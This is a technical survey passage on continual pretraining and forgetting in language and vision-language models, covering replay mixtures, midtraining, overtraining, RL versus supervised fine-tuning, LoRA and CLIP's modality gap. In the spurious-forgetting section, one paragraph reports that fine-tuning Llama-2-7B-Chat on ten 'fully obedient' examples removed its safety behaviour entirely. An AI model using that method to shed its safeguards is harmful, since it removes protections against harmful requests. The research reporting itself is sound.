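The choice of new data can also limit a model's performance. Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that filtering image-text pairs with an existing CLIP model, as LAION's creators did, favors older material. On their largest dataset, models trained on the filtered pairs did 6% better on the standard tests but over 5% worse on the time-stamped retrieval task.

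### Monthly updates to a language model

For language models, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) used 114 releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, containing 2.9 trillion tokens. Its main models had 3 billion parameters. Each started with 110 billion tokens from the first release and then went through 113 updates. In the longer runs, each update used about 3 billion tokens, bringing the total to 440 billion.

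Retraining from scratch roughly every two years produced seven models and used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as one longer continual run.

Li and colleagues compared several learning-rate schedules, two replay mixtures, and two methods that use no old data. One of these two methods penalizes changes in the model's outputs. The other, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier months. Each score below is a model's log-perplexity minus that of a model retrained on all months up to July 2024, so lower is better and zero means the two models are equally good.

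| Method | Earlier months | Same month |
|---|---:|---:|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half of each update from old months | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old, with a falling maximum rate | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

The fourth method matched the retrained series on earlier months and beat it on the current month. The series does badly on current text because its newest model can be almost two years old. Penalizing changes in the outputs made almost no difference.

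Giving every month an equal share of the training data works for a few updates but not for a hundred, because by the hundredth month only 1% of the data in the update would be new. The best learning rate also differed from the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' recipe. With small, frequent updates, the best maximum rate for each month was one-thirtieth of the maximum used in the first stage of training.

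### Knowledge that needs more or less replay

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. The next table shows the same kind of score on text from around the time of each update.

| Test text | No replay | Half old | Equal share per month | Retraining every two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
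| Answers to programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Mathematics changes slowly, and the most useful pages for it were in crawls from before 2016. NumPy, an old library for numerical computing, is also best represented in the earlier crawls. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, came out in 2016, so replaying text from 2013 to 2015 uses training time without teaching the model anything about PyTorch. Models also did better on Stack Overflow, where answers depend on current software, when trained on less old data.

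Replay made little difference to models' knowledge of Wikipedia facts, even those that had not changed. Models often did best on a given month's facts years after training on that month's crawl, perhaps partly because later crawls repeat old facts. That would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that new crawls contain a lot of old text. Web data can therefore include some replay even if the developer adds none.

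### Predicting the best mixture

Trying many replay shares at full scale would use up much of the saving. *CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to predict the right share from a few runs. Let R be the proportion of new, specialized data in the mixture, with general data making up the rest. The critical mixture ratio (CMR) is the largest R for which the loss on general data stops rising by the end of training and finishes no more than a chosen tolerance ε above its starting value. With a smaller R, the model learns less about the new field than it could, while a larger R makes it lose too much general ability.

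For a fixed amount of training, they found that both losses follow a power law in R:

L(R) = α · R^s + β

The constants α, s and β differ between the general loss and the loss on the new field. A developer can train with a few values of R, fit the curve for the general loss, and find where it crosses the limit. For example, suppose the general loss starts at 2.00, the tolerance is 0.02, and the fitted curve is 0.5 · R³ + 1.99. The curve reaches the limit of 2.02 when R³ = 0.06, or R ≈ 0.39, so the mixture should be about 39% new data and 61% old. The developer can extend the prediction to longer runs with a similar power law in the number of training tokens.

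Gu and colleagues pretrained models on 200 billion tokens of general data (Chinese, English and code), then continued for 20 billion tokens on mixtures of general data and financial text. The predicted critical mixture ratio (CMR) was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% for one with 940 million, so the larger model could take in a slightly higher proportion of new data. For academic papers, which were more common than financial text in the general data, the smaller model's CMR was 36.7%.

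These values imply 63–70% replay, far more than the 25% that worked for German. The main reason is probably that Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a low average loss, while the CMR limits forgetting. Even with 50% replay, their German model ended 0.07 above its starting loss on the Pile, which a strict tolerance would rule out. Developers therefore have to decide how much forgetting is acceptable before they can use the formula to choose the replay share.

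### Aligning the gradients of old and new data

Replay would cost less if each old example protected more of what the model knows. Whether a step on new data harms old knowledge depends on the gradients. If g_new and g_old are the gradients of the loss on a new and an old example, a small step of size β on the new example changes the old loss by about

ΔL_old ≈ −β · (g_old · g_new)

Suppose g_new = (1, 2) and β = 0.01. If g_old = (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the old loss falls by 0.04, so learning the new example also helps with the old one. If g_old = (2, −3), the dot product is −4 and the old loss rises by 0.04.

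Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, combined replay with Reptile, a method that encourages positive dot products. After every 500 batches, it moves the weights most of the way back to where they were:

θ_t ← θ_{t−500} + 0.1 · (θ_t − θ_{t−500})

Earlier theory shows that, for small steps, this approximately minimizes the loss on the batches while increasing the dot products between their gradients. Because the batches contain both old and new text, training should favor updates that improve the model on both. The extra computation is negligible.

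Abbes and colleagues trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. On three English tests of common sense and medical questions, the 560-million-parameter model averaged 66.4% with 25% replay, 65.4% with Reptile alone and 67.5% with both. A model trained on all three languages together averaged 67.3%. The combination gave no clear average gain at 1 billion parameters but a large one at 6 billion, where it scored 76.8% and joint training scored 72.6%. The researchers had not expected the continual model to beat joint training by so much, and three tests are limited evidence that the order of languages helps.

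Abbes and colleagues added replay on top of the new data, so 25% replay required a third more computation and 50% replay doubled it. They compared this with using the same computation to train a larger model. Adding 25% replay worked better than enlarging the model, but increasing replay from 25% to 50% worked worse.

### Replaying what the model forgets

A fixed share of replayed data devotes as much training to knowledge the model has kept as to knowledge it is losing. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposed choosing each batch according to what the model still has to learn and what it has forgotten.

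They first train a copy of the model on the new data alone, to estimate how low the loss there can go. During the actual training, they give each candidate text x a score:

- for new text, the current model's loss on x minus the specialized copy's loss
- for old text, the current model's loss on x minus the original model's loss

The texts with the highest scores go into the batch. For example, a new legal document scores 0.3 if its current loss is 2.4 and the specialist's loss on it is 2.1. An old web page whose loss has risen from 2.1 to 2.6 scores 0.5, so it takes priority over the legal document. A mathematics text whose loss is unchanged scores zero.

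At the start, the model is identical to the original, so all old texts score zero and training concentrates on new data. As the model forgets, replay increases, reaching 19–32% of the batch by the end of the runs. When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on German, the method sampled the most badly forgotten kinds of web text at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data, and mathematics textbooks at less than their share.

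With adaptive replay, the same model learned as much on legal text as with 10% fixed replay, but its loss on general data rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. The advantage was smaller against a well-chosen fixed share of replay data. In a test on German with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, general loss rose by 0.024 with adaptive replay, 0.027 with 32% fixed replay and 0.483 without replay. Fixed replay did slightly better on multiple-choice tests. The main benefit of adaptive replay is that the developer doesn't have to find the right share by trial and error.

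The method requires extra computation because it needs the specialized copy and scores twice as many texts as it trains on. A smaller model can do this work. A 4-billion-parameter model chose all the batches for the 35-billion-parameter model.

Any form of replay also requires old data. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes replay as still competitive at pretraining scale but notes its storage requirements and privacy problems. People who adapt someone else's model may have no access to its training data. Thede and colleagues had to substitute Nemotron's data for Qwen's, and adaptive replay then had a smaller advantage on the multiple-choice tests.

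### Midtraining in 2026

Midtraining, which prepares a model for fine-tuning, is also a form of continual pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026) presents NVIDIA's recipe for preparing models to work as software agents, which read code, run commands and correct their own mistakes.

The shift is large. The base model had trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with almost no examples of agents at work, while midtraining uses passages of up to 256,000 tokens. The mixture is:

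| Data | Share |
|---|---:|
| Code changes with the discussions around them | 40.8% |
| Whole code repositories | 20.0% |
| Replay of pretraining data | 20.0% |
| Records of agents at work | 10.0% |
| Other long documents | 5.0% |
| Edit histories | 3.0% |
| Logs from building and testing software | 1.2% |

Singhal and colleagues then fine-tuned models with and without midtraining in the same way. For a 30-billion-parameter model, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, from 60.7% to 64.5%. On a version with more programming languages, the score rose from 55.8% to 62.8%. A 120-billion-parameter model improved from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, but fell by 1 to 2 points on two other tests. Each comparison is a single run, so drops that small may be due to chance.

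They began with 20% replay as a reasonable default. After 65 billion tokens, the larger model's average scores for general knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense were all within 1.2 points of their starting values. Raising replay to 40% brought no clear benefit, so they kept 20%.

Even with that share, too high a learning rate caused forgetting. The smaller model scored 79.7% on a set of mathematics problems before midtraining. After 100 billion tokens, it scored 78.8% with a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, 74.3% with 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 61.7% with 5 × 10⁻⁵. But higher rates gave larger gains on agent tasks after fine-tuning. NVIDIA chose the highest of these rates for the smaller model, accepting some loss of general ability, and the lowest for the larger one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow midtraining, can cause further forgetting.

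### When to retrain from scratch

The compute saved by continual pretraining depends on how much of the data is new. For a model trained on 300 billion tokens, continuing on another 300 billion takes half the compute of retraining on all 600 billion. Continuing on 3 trillion new tokens instead saves only about 9%, which may not be worth the risk of forgetting.

The saving from continual training also depends on how many versions the developer needs. The 2.6-fold saving in TiC-LM comes from comparing one continually updated model with seven retrained ones. The last of the seven, with data up to July 2024, was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the longer continual runs. A developer who needed a single model in July 2024 and had none to start from would have done better to train it once on all the data.

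Retraining also keeps a small lead on 22 standard tests of general ability, where the July 2024 model averaged 50.6% and the best continual model 50.1%. When Li and colleagues took the model trained on May 2013 data and trained it on the other 113 months all at once, it averaged 49.9%. Part of the gap may come from starting with old data, whatever the order of the later updates. On NumPy documentation, no continual method came close to retraining.

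A new model design is another reason to train from scratch, because existing weights fit the old network and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues kept a tokenizer built for the Pile even when they trained on German. They warn that the tokenizer could become the main limit on performance as new data differ more from the text it was built for.

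## Forgetting during later training

Developers often repeat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for later versions of a model, and each round can cause the model to lose some of what it learned in earlier ones. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for measuring forgetting across the whole sequence of training stages.

"Forgetting" refers to two kinds of decline in performance. The first occurs when a model trained on a sequence of domains learns task A, then task B, and gets worse at A. The second occurs when specialization reduces a model's general ability, which can happen in later training. For example, after further training only on chemistry questions, a model may do worse at coding or common sense. Researchers measure the first by retesting the model on task A and the second with broad benchmarks. Feature distortion is a separate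 problem that affects the fine-tuned task itself.

### Model size

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained models forget less. They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million images, trained them on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, and then trained them on the other five. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Larger size did not clearly reduce forgetting in networks without pretraining.

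Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in turn, including simplifying text and writing headlines, and tested the models' general knowledge with four-option exam questions.

| Parameters | Score before (%) | Score after five tasks (%) | Average relative loss (%) |
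|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 |

The last column is the relative fall in score, (R₀ − R_m) / R₀, averaged over the groups of subjects and over the five stages m. Random guessing scores 25% on these questions, and every model ended close to that. The larger models lost more mainly because they started with higher scores, as Luo and colleagues suggest. On reasoning tests, the largest model fell from 59.2% to 49.2% and the smallest from 47.4% to 42.0%, so the largest again lost more but still finished ahead.

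The two studies also differ in method. Ramasesh and colleagues retested an earlier task and tried many learning rates, so they compared the best trade-off each network could reach. Luo and colleagues tested general ability at a single learning rate, which may have suited some model sizes better than others.

In later studies, larger models mostly forget less when forgetting is measured by loss on pretraining data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on scientific papers could undo up to 80% of a small model's progress in pretraining, while larger models kept more of theirs. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same pretraining loss and also found that larger ones forgot less.

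The pattern is much weaker for individual abilities, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will keep a particular one. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most of the abilities it tested, although smaller models lost more of their skill at citing sources.

### Longer pretraining

Developers often train small models on far more text than expected for their size, because small models take little compute to run. The extra training improves the base model but can also make it easier to damage in later training.

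In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on science questions, similar to a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. When they added vision to the model instead, longer pretraining led to larger drops in scores on several language tests.

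These copies came from a single training run, so their learning rates differed too. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

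Suppose extra pretraining lowers perplexity from 20 to 19, but fine-tuning then raises it by 3 instead of 1. The finished model has a perplexity of 22 instead of 21, so the extra pretraining has made it worse. Smaller fine-tuning steps can delay this effect, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

Marek and colleagues attribute the effect to limited capacity. A language model can store only about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a small model trained for long enough has to overwrite old information to store anything new. They pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, every improvement in Spanish made it worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English.

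Springer and colleagues did not find the problem in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have reached the point where the problem begins.

### Lost access and lost knowledge

A lower score does not prove that a model has lost what it knew. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* using facts about invented people, so they knew exactly what the model had learned and when.

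In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about those people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the damaged model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning included no facts about the second half, so correct answers about them had to come from knowledge still in the weights. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Most of the drop was therefore what they call spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

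They report a similar recovery in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because the score counts only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had simply learned to refuse everything would also score well.

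Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can become inaccessible and then return without any replay. Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of many people, some born in Europe and some in Asia, and then trains on new people who were all born in Asia. All questions about birthplaces have something in common, so the first updates push every answer towards Asia. In their simplified model, the internal state h for an old fact changes at the rate

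dh/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

where α measures how much the questions have in common and δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts. The old facts all shift together, so the differences between them survive, but the model now gives Asian answers for Europeans.

Transformers rescale their internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies each person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes with identifying them, and training reverses it. The model's recall of the Europeans then partly recovers. However, smaller changes specific to each fact continue to build up and cause slow, lasting forgetting.

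Palit and colleagues trained a Transformer on invented biographies and found that subtracting the shared shift removed the sudden collapse. In an existing language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. When the new answers were spread as widely as the old ones, forgetting was steady, with no collapse to reverse.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation with an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules quickly suppressed the model's use of those rules, but its internal representation of them deteriorated only after much longer training. Fine-tuning meant to remove an ability may therefore suppress the behavior while leaving the underlying representation in place.

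### RL's Razor

Some training methods cause less forgetting than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning. Each method was used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

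In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the average score on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it, most sharply after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. They measured this distance by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a question x, with starting model π₀ and tuned model π, it is

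KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · ln [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The result is then averaged over questions from the new task.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training leaves these unchanged, the divergence is 0. If the model is instead trained on example answers that always use B, the probabilities might end at 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is then 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. Both trained models always answer correctly, but only the second has moved away from the starting model.

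Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, using a small network that had learned to recognize both digits and clothing. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network had many equally good solutions. A curve based on KL divergence predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing with an R² of 0.96, whichever training method they used. Measures of how much the weights had changed reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71.

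In the digit task, it was also possible to calculate the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers the model ends up giving, not from the algorithm.

Supervised fine-tuning takes its answers from outside, while reinforcement learning takes them from the model:

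Supervised loss = −E [ ln π(y | x) ], with y from the example answers

Reinforcement loss = −E [ A(x, y) · ln π(y | x) ], with y from π

Here A(x, y) is positive for better answers and negative for worse ones. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers without penalizing wrong ones. This worked about as well as GRPO. Learning from both right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The difference that mattered was therefore training on the model's own outputs, which researchers call on-policy training.

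Suppose the starting model π₀ gives correct answers A and B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. If we sample from it and keep only the correct answers, 75% are A and 25% are B, the same three-to-one ratio as before. A model π with this distribution has a divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) of ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A model that learns to answer only B is also always right, but its divergence is ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

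Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the model closest to the starting one among those that are always correct. They named this principle after Occam's razor. They acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a large change in the model's behavior on the new task should damage unrelated abilities.

### Exceptions and objections

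Some later results support the link between forgetting and KL divergence. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models fine-tuned on school mathematics scored lower on safety and helpfulness the further they had moved from their starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

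*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect exceptions. Forgetting is bounded if the model's behavior on the old task's data stays close to what it was. Staying close on the new data protects the old task only if the two kinds of data are similar. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions could answer them almost as before, yet write poetry differently.

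The benefit of on-policy training may also depend on other differences between the methods. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the predictions of larger teachers, on text written by either the student or the teacher. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference.

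This shows that changing the source of the training text is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that lowering the learning rate can be an easier fix. It does not refute RL's Razor, though, because Piskorz and colleagues had every student imitate the same teacher, whereas supervised and reinforcement learning can lead to very different answers.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and developers often have only example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the examples differently. In their method, SDFT, one model acts as both student and teacher:

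1. The student answers a question without help.
2. The teacher, with an expert's answer added to its prompt, assigns probabilities to each next token of the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solved 42% of problems without the expert's answer and 100% with it. The model given the answer served as the teacher. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning, so the teacher was both accurate and fairly close to the original.

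Shenfeld and colleagues then trained a model on science questions, tool use and medical questions, one after another. The model kept its earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill got worse once training on the next began. The model also learned new facts better with SDFT. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, it answered 98% of indirect questions correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers.

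SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student model sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." even when it had not been given a text.

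A related method did badly over a longer sequence. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback as well as the question. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, but by the end of the sequence it had fallen to 34.4%. The tool use score ended at 9.9%, down from its original 48.9%. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

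Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to training on every token, which reinforces the teacher's quirks of wording and format along with useful behavior. When the teacher's weights follow the student's, these quirks can feed back into the teacher. With the fastest teacher updates, the model collapsed after the third task. In a separate test on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only at intervals raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

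SDPO did the most harm to performance on tasks moderately similar to the training data. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell after SDPO training on any one of the four subjects, while scores on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. Testing only very similar and very different tasks could therefore miss the worst losses.

### Changing fewer weights

Another approach limits what training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

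W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

A small update to a model's weights can still disturb a lot of old knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more of the original text than with full fine-tuning. In visual question-answering tests by Huang and colleagues, however, LoRA seemed to prevent some forgetting. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but this does not directly protect any particular ability.

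Freezing part of the network is simpler. In the experiment with invented people, Zheng and colleagues froze the layers nearest the input, because changes to those layers had disrupted the original task most. This raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods that don't use old data reached 22%.

Sparse methods update only selected weights. Some give each task its own part of the network. Others add a large memory table and read only a few entries for each input, so training can store new facts in entries rarely used for older material.

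Sparse weight updates alone are not evidence that a model is protected from forgetting. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, 85–90% of weights stayed practically unchanged at the lower learning rate and 52–60% at the higher one. Forgetting was worse when updates were less sparse, but the higher learning rate could have caused both the extra forgetting and the lower sparsity. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparse updates in their reinforcement learning runs to a number format too coarse to record small changes. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, but performance was the same.

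### Replay during fine-tuning

Replay, already common in continual pretraining, protects old abilities more directly. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* reports that a fine-tuning mix with even 1% pretraining data reduces forgetting.

Replay can also improve the new skill. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They compared models with the same total number of training steps. Models without replay would have needed 1.87 times as many instruction tokens, 1.49 times as many mathematics tokens or 1.09 times as many code tokens to match those with it.

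Replay helped most when the new kind of data was rare in pretraining. With 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, it raised web-navigation accuracy by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Kotha and Liang did not have Llama's training data, so they used similar public datasets. They also trained for longer at this scale, since training on the same amount of new data takes twice as many steps when half the data is replayed.

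A language model can also write its own replay data. Marek and colleagues start it with only the marker that opens a document, and it produces text resembling its pretraining data, such as research abstracts and computer code. They then minimize

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_replay is the KL divergence between the original and current models on this text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training discourages changes in the model's predictions on old kinds of text while it learns the new task.

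They used this to teach a 1-billion-parameter Llama model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, both with the model's own text and with another model's public pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on that public data caused more forgetting than no replay did, perhaps because the model had to learn another unfamiliar mix of text.

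Replay also let Marek and colleagues use a high learning rate without much forgetting, so training took fewer steps. Replay doesn't add capacity, however, so a small model that is already nearly full still has to lose old knowledge to learn more.

### Learning after release

In early 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues described AI systems as static after deployment because the systems could use retrieved documents and new prompts but did not update their weights from experience. Developers still train new versions of released models, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

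Hou and colleagues describe a shift in research towards systems that learn without changing the model's weights. These systems can store memories between conversations, save working procedures as reusable skills, or revise their own instructions after feedback. Because the weights stay the same, a new skill can't overwrite an old one inside the model, but the system may still retrieve the wrong memory or follow an outdated procedure.

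## Shifted images and text in vision-language models

The input to a vision-language model can contain unfamiliar images, unfamiliar text or unfamiliar combinations of the two. Researchers first studied these shifts in models like CLIP, and later in chat models that answer questions about images.

### The modality gap

CLIP's embeddings all have length 1, so each is a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Because training pulls matching pairs together, one might expect a photo of a dog and the caption "a photo of a dog" to end up in nearly the same place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap: Understanding the Modality Gap in Multi-modal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that they don't. CLIP's images occupy one region of the sphere and its captions another. The researchers called this the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the average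 image embedding and the average caption embedding:

Δ_gap = (1/n) Σ x_i − (1/n) Σ y_i

The gap between images and text had a length of 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photos, compared with 1.41 between two points at right angles on the same sphere. Similar models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences also had a gap.

CLIP can classify images despite the gap because it only has to rank captions. If we ignore the rescaling, moving every caption by the same vector c adds the same amount, x·c, to image x's similarity to each caption. If a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat", and the move lowers both by 0.10, "dog" still ranks first. The gap causes more trouble in a search that ranks photos and text together, where a photo can be closer to an unrelated photo than to its own description.

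The gap also exists on the training data, so it is not itself a distribution shift. It becomes one when a developer trains a classifier on caption embeddings and then applies it to images.

### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the networks' random starting weights. They measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.47 for CLIP's image network and 0.51 for its text network. Random vectors with that many dimensions would have an average similarity close to 0, so each network's embeddings occupy only a narrow cone of the space.

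These cones exist before training. An untrained ResNet's embeddings had an average similarity of 0.99, and cones appeared even when the inputs were random noise. The cause seems to be the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. One common step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the opposite vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are only 90 degrees apart. Over many layers, such steps push embeddings together. Each random initialization also produces a different cone, so the embeddings from CLIP's two networks are already separated when training begins.

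Training then fails to bring CLIP's image and caption embeddings together. When Liang and colleagues moved them towards each other at CLIP's final temperature, τ = 1/100, the contrastive loss rose, and it was lowest at the original distance. This effect faded at higher temperatures, and fine-tuning with τ at 1/10 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap between them.

They suspected that mismatched pairs were partly why closing the gap increased the loss. In a simulation with six image–caption pairs, two images were closer to each other's captions than to their own. After they removed those mismatches, closing the gap no longer increased the loss. Mismatches add more to the loss when the temperature is low. With two candidate captions, an image whose wrong caption is more similar by 0.05 has a loss of ln(1 + e⁵) ≈ 5.0 at τ = 1/100, but only ln(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.97 at τ = 1/10.

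To separate the two causes, the researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch. With ordinary random weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the caption embeddings close to the image embeddings, the gap started at 0.04 but still grew to 0.75. Training can therefore create a gap even when the embeddings start close together, but the final gap is larger when they start far apart.

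Later work attributes the gap more to training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the suspected causes, including the separate cones, and a gap still remained after training. It proposes the name "contrastive gap" because contrastive training, rather than the difference between images and text, seems to produce it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further proposed causes, including too little training and an information bias in the data, as when a caption leaves out most of what a photo shows. It also notes that most researchers had tested their explanations on only a small number of pairs. Several of these causes could act at once.

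### Effect on accuracy

Closing the gap does not reliably make CLIP more accurate. Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings by different amounts and recorded the best accuracy on five tasks, in percent:

| Task | Original gap | Best adjusted gap | Direction of change |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 90.8 | Larger |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 67.4 | Smaller |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 54.1 | 56.5 | Smaller |
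| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.9 | 54.0 | Larger |
| Hateful memes | 58.0 | 58.1 | Larger |

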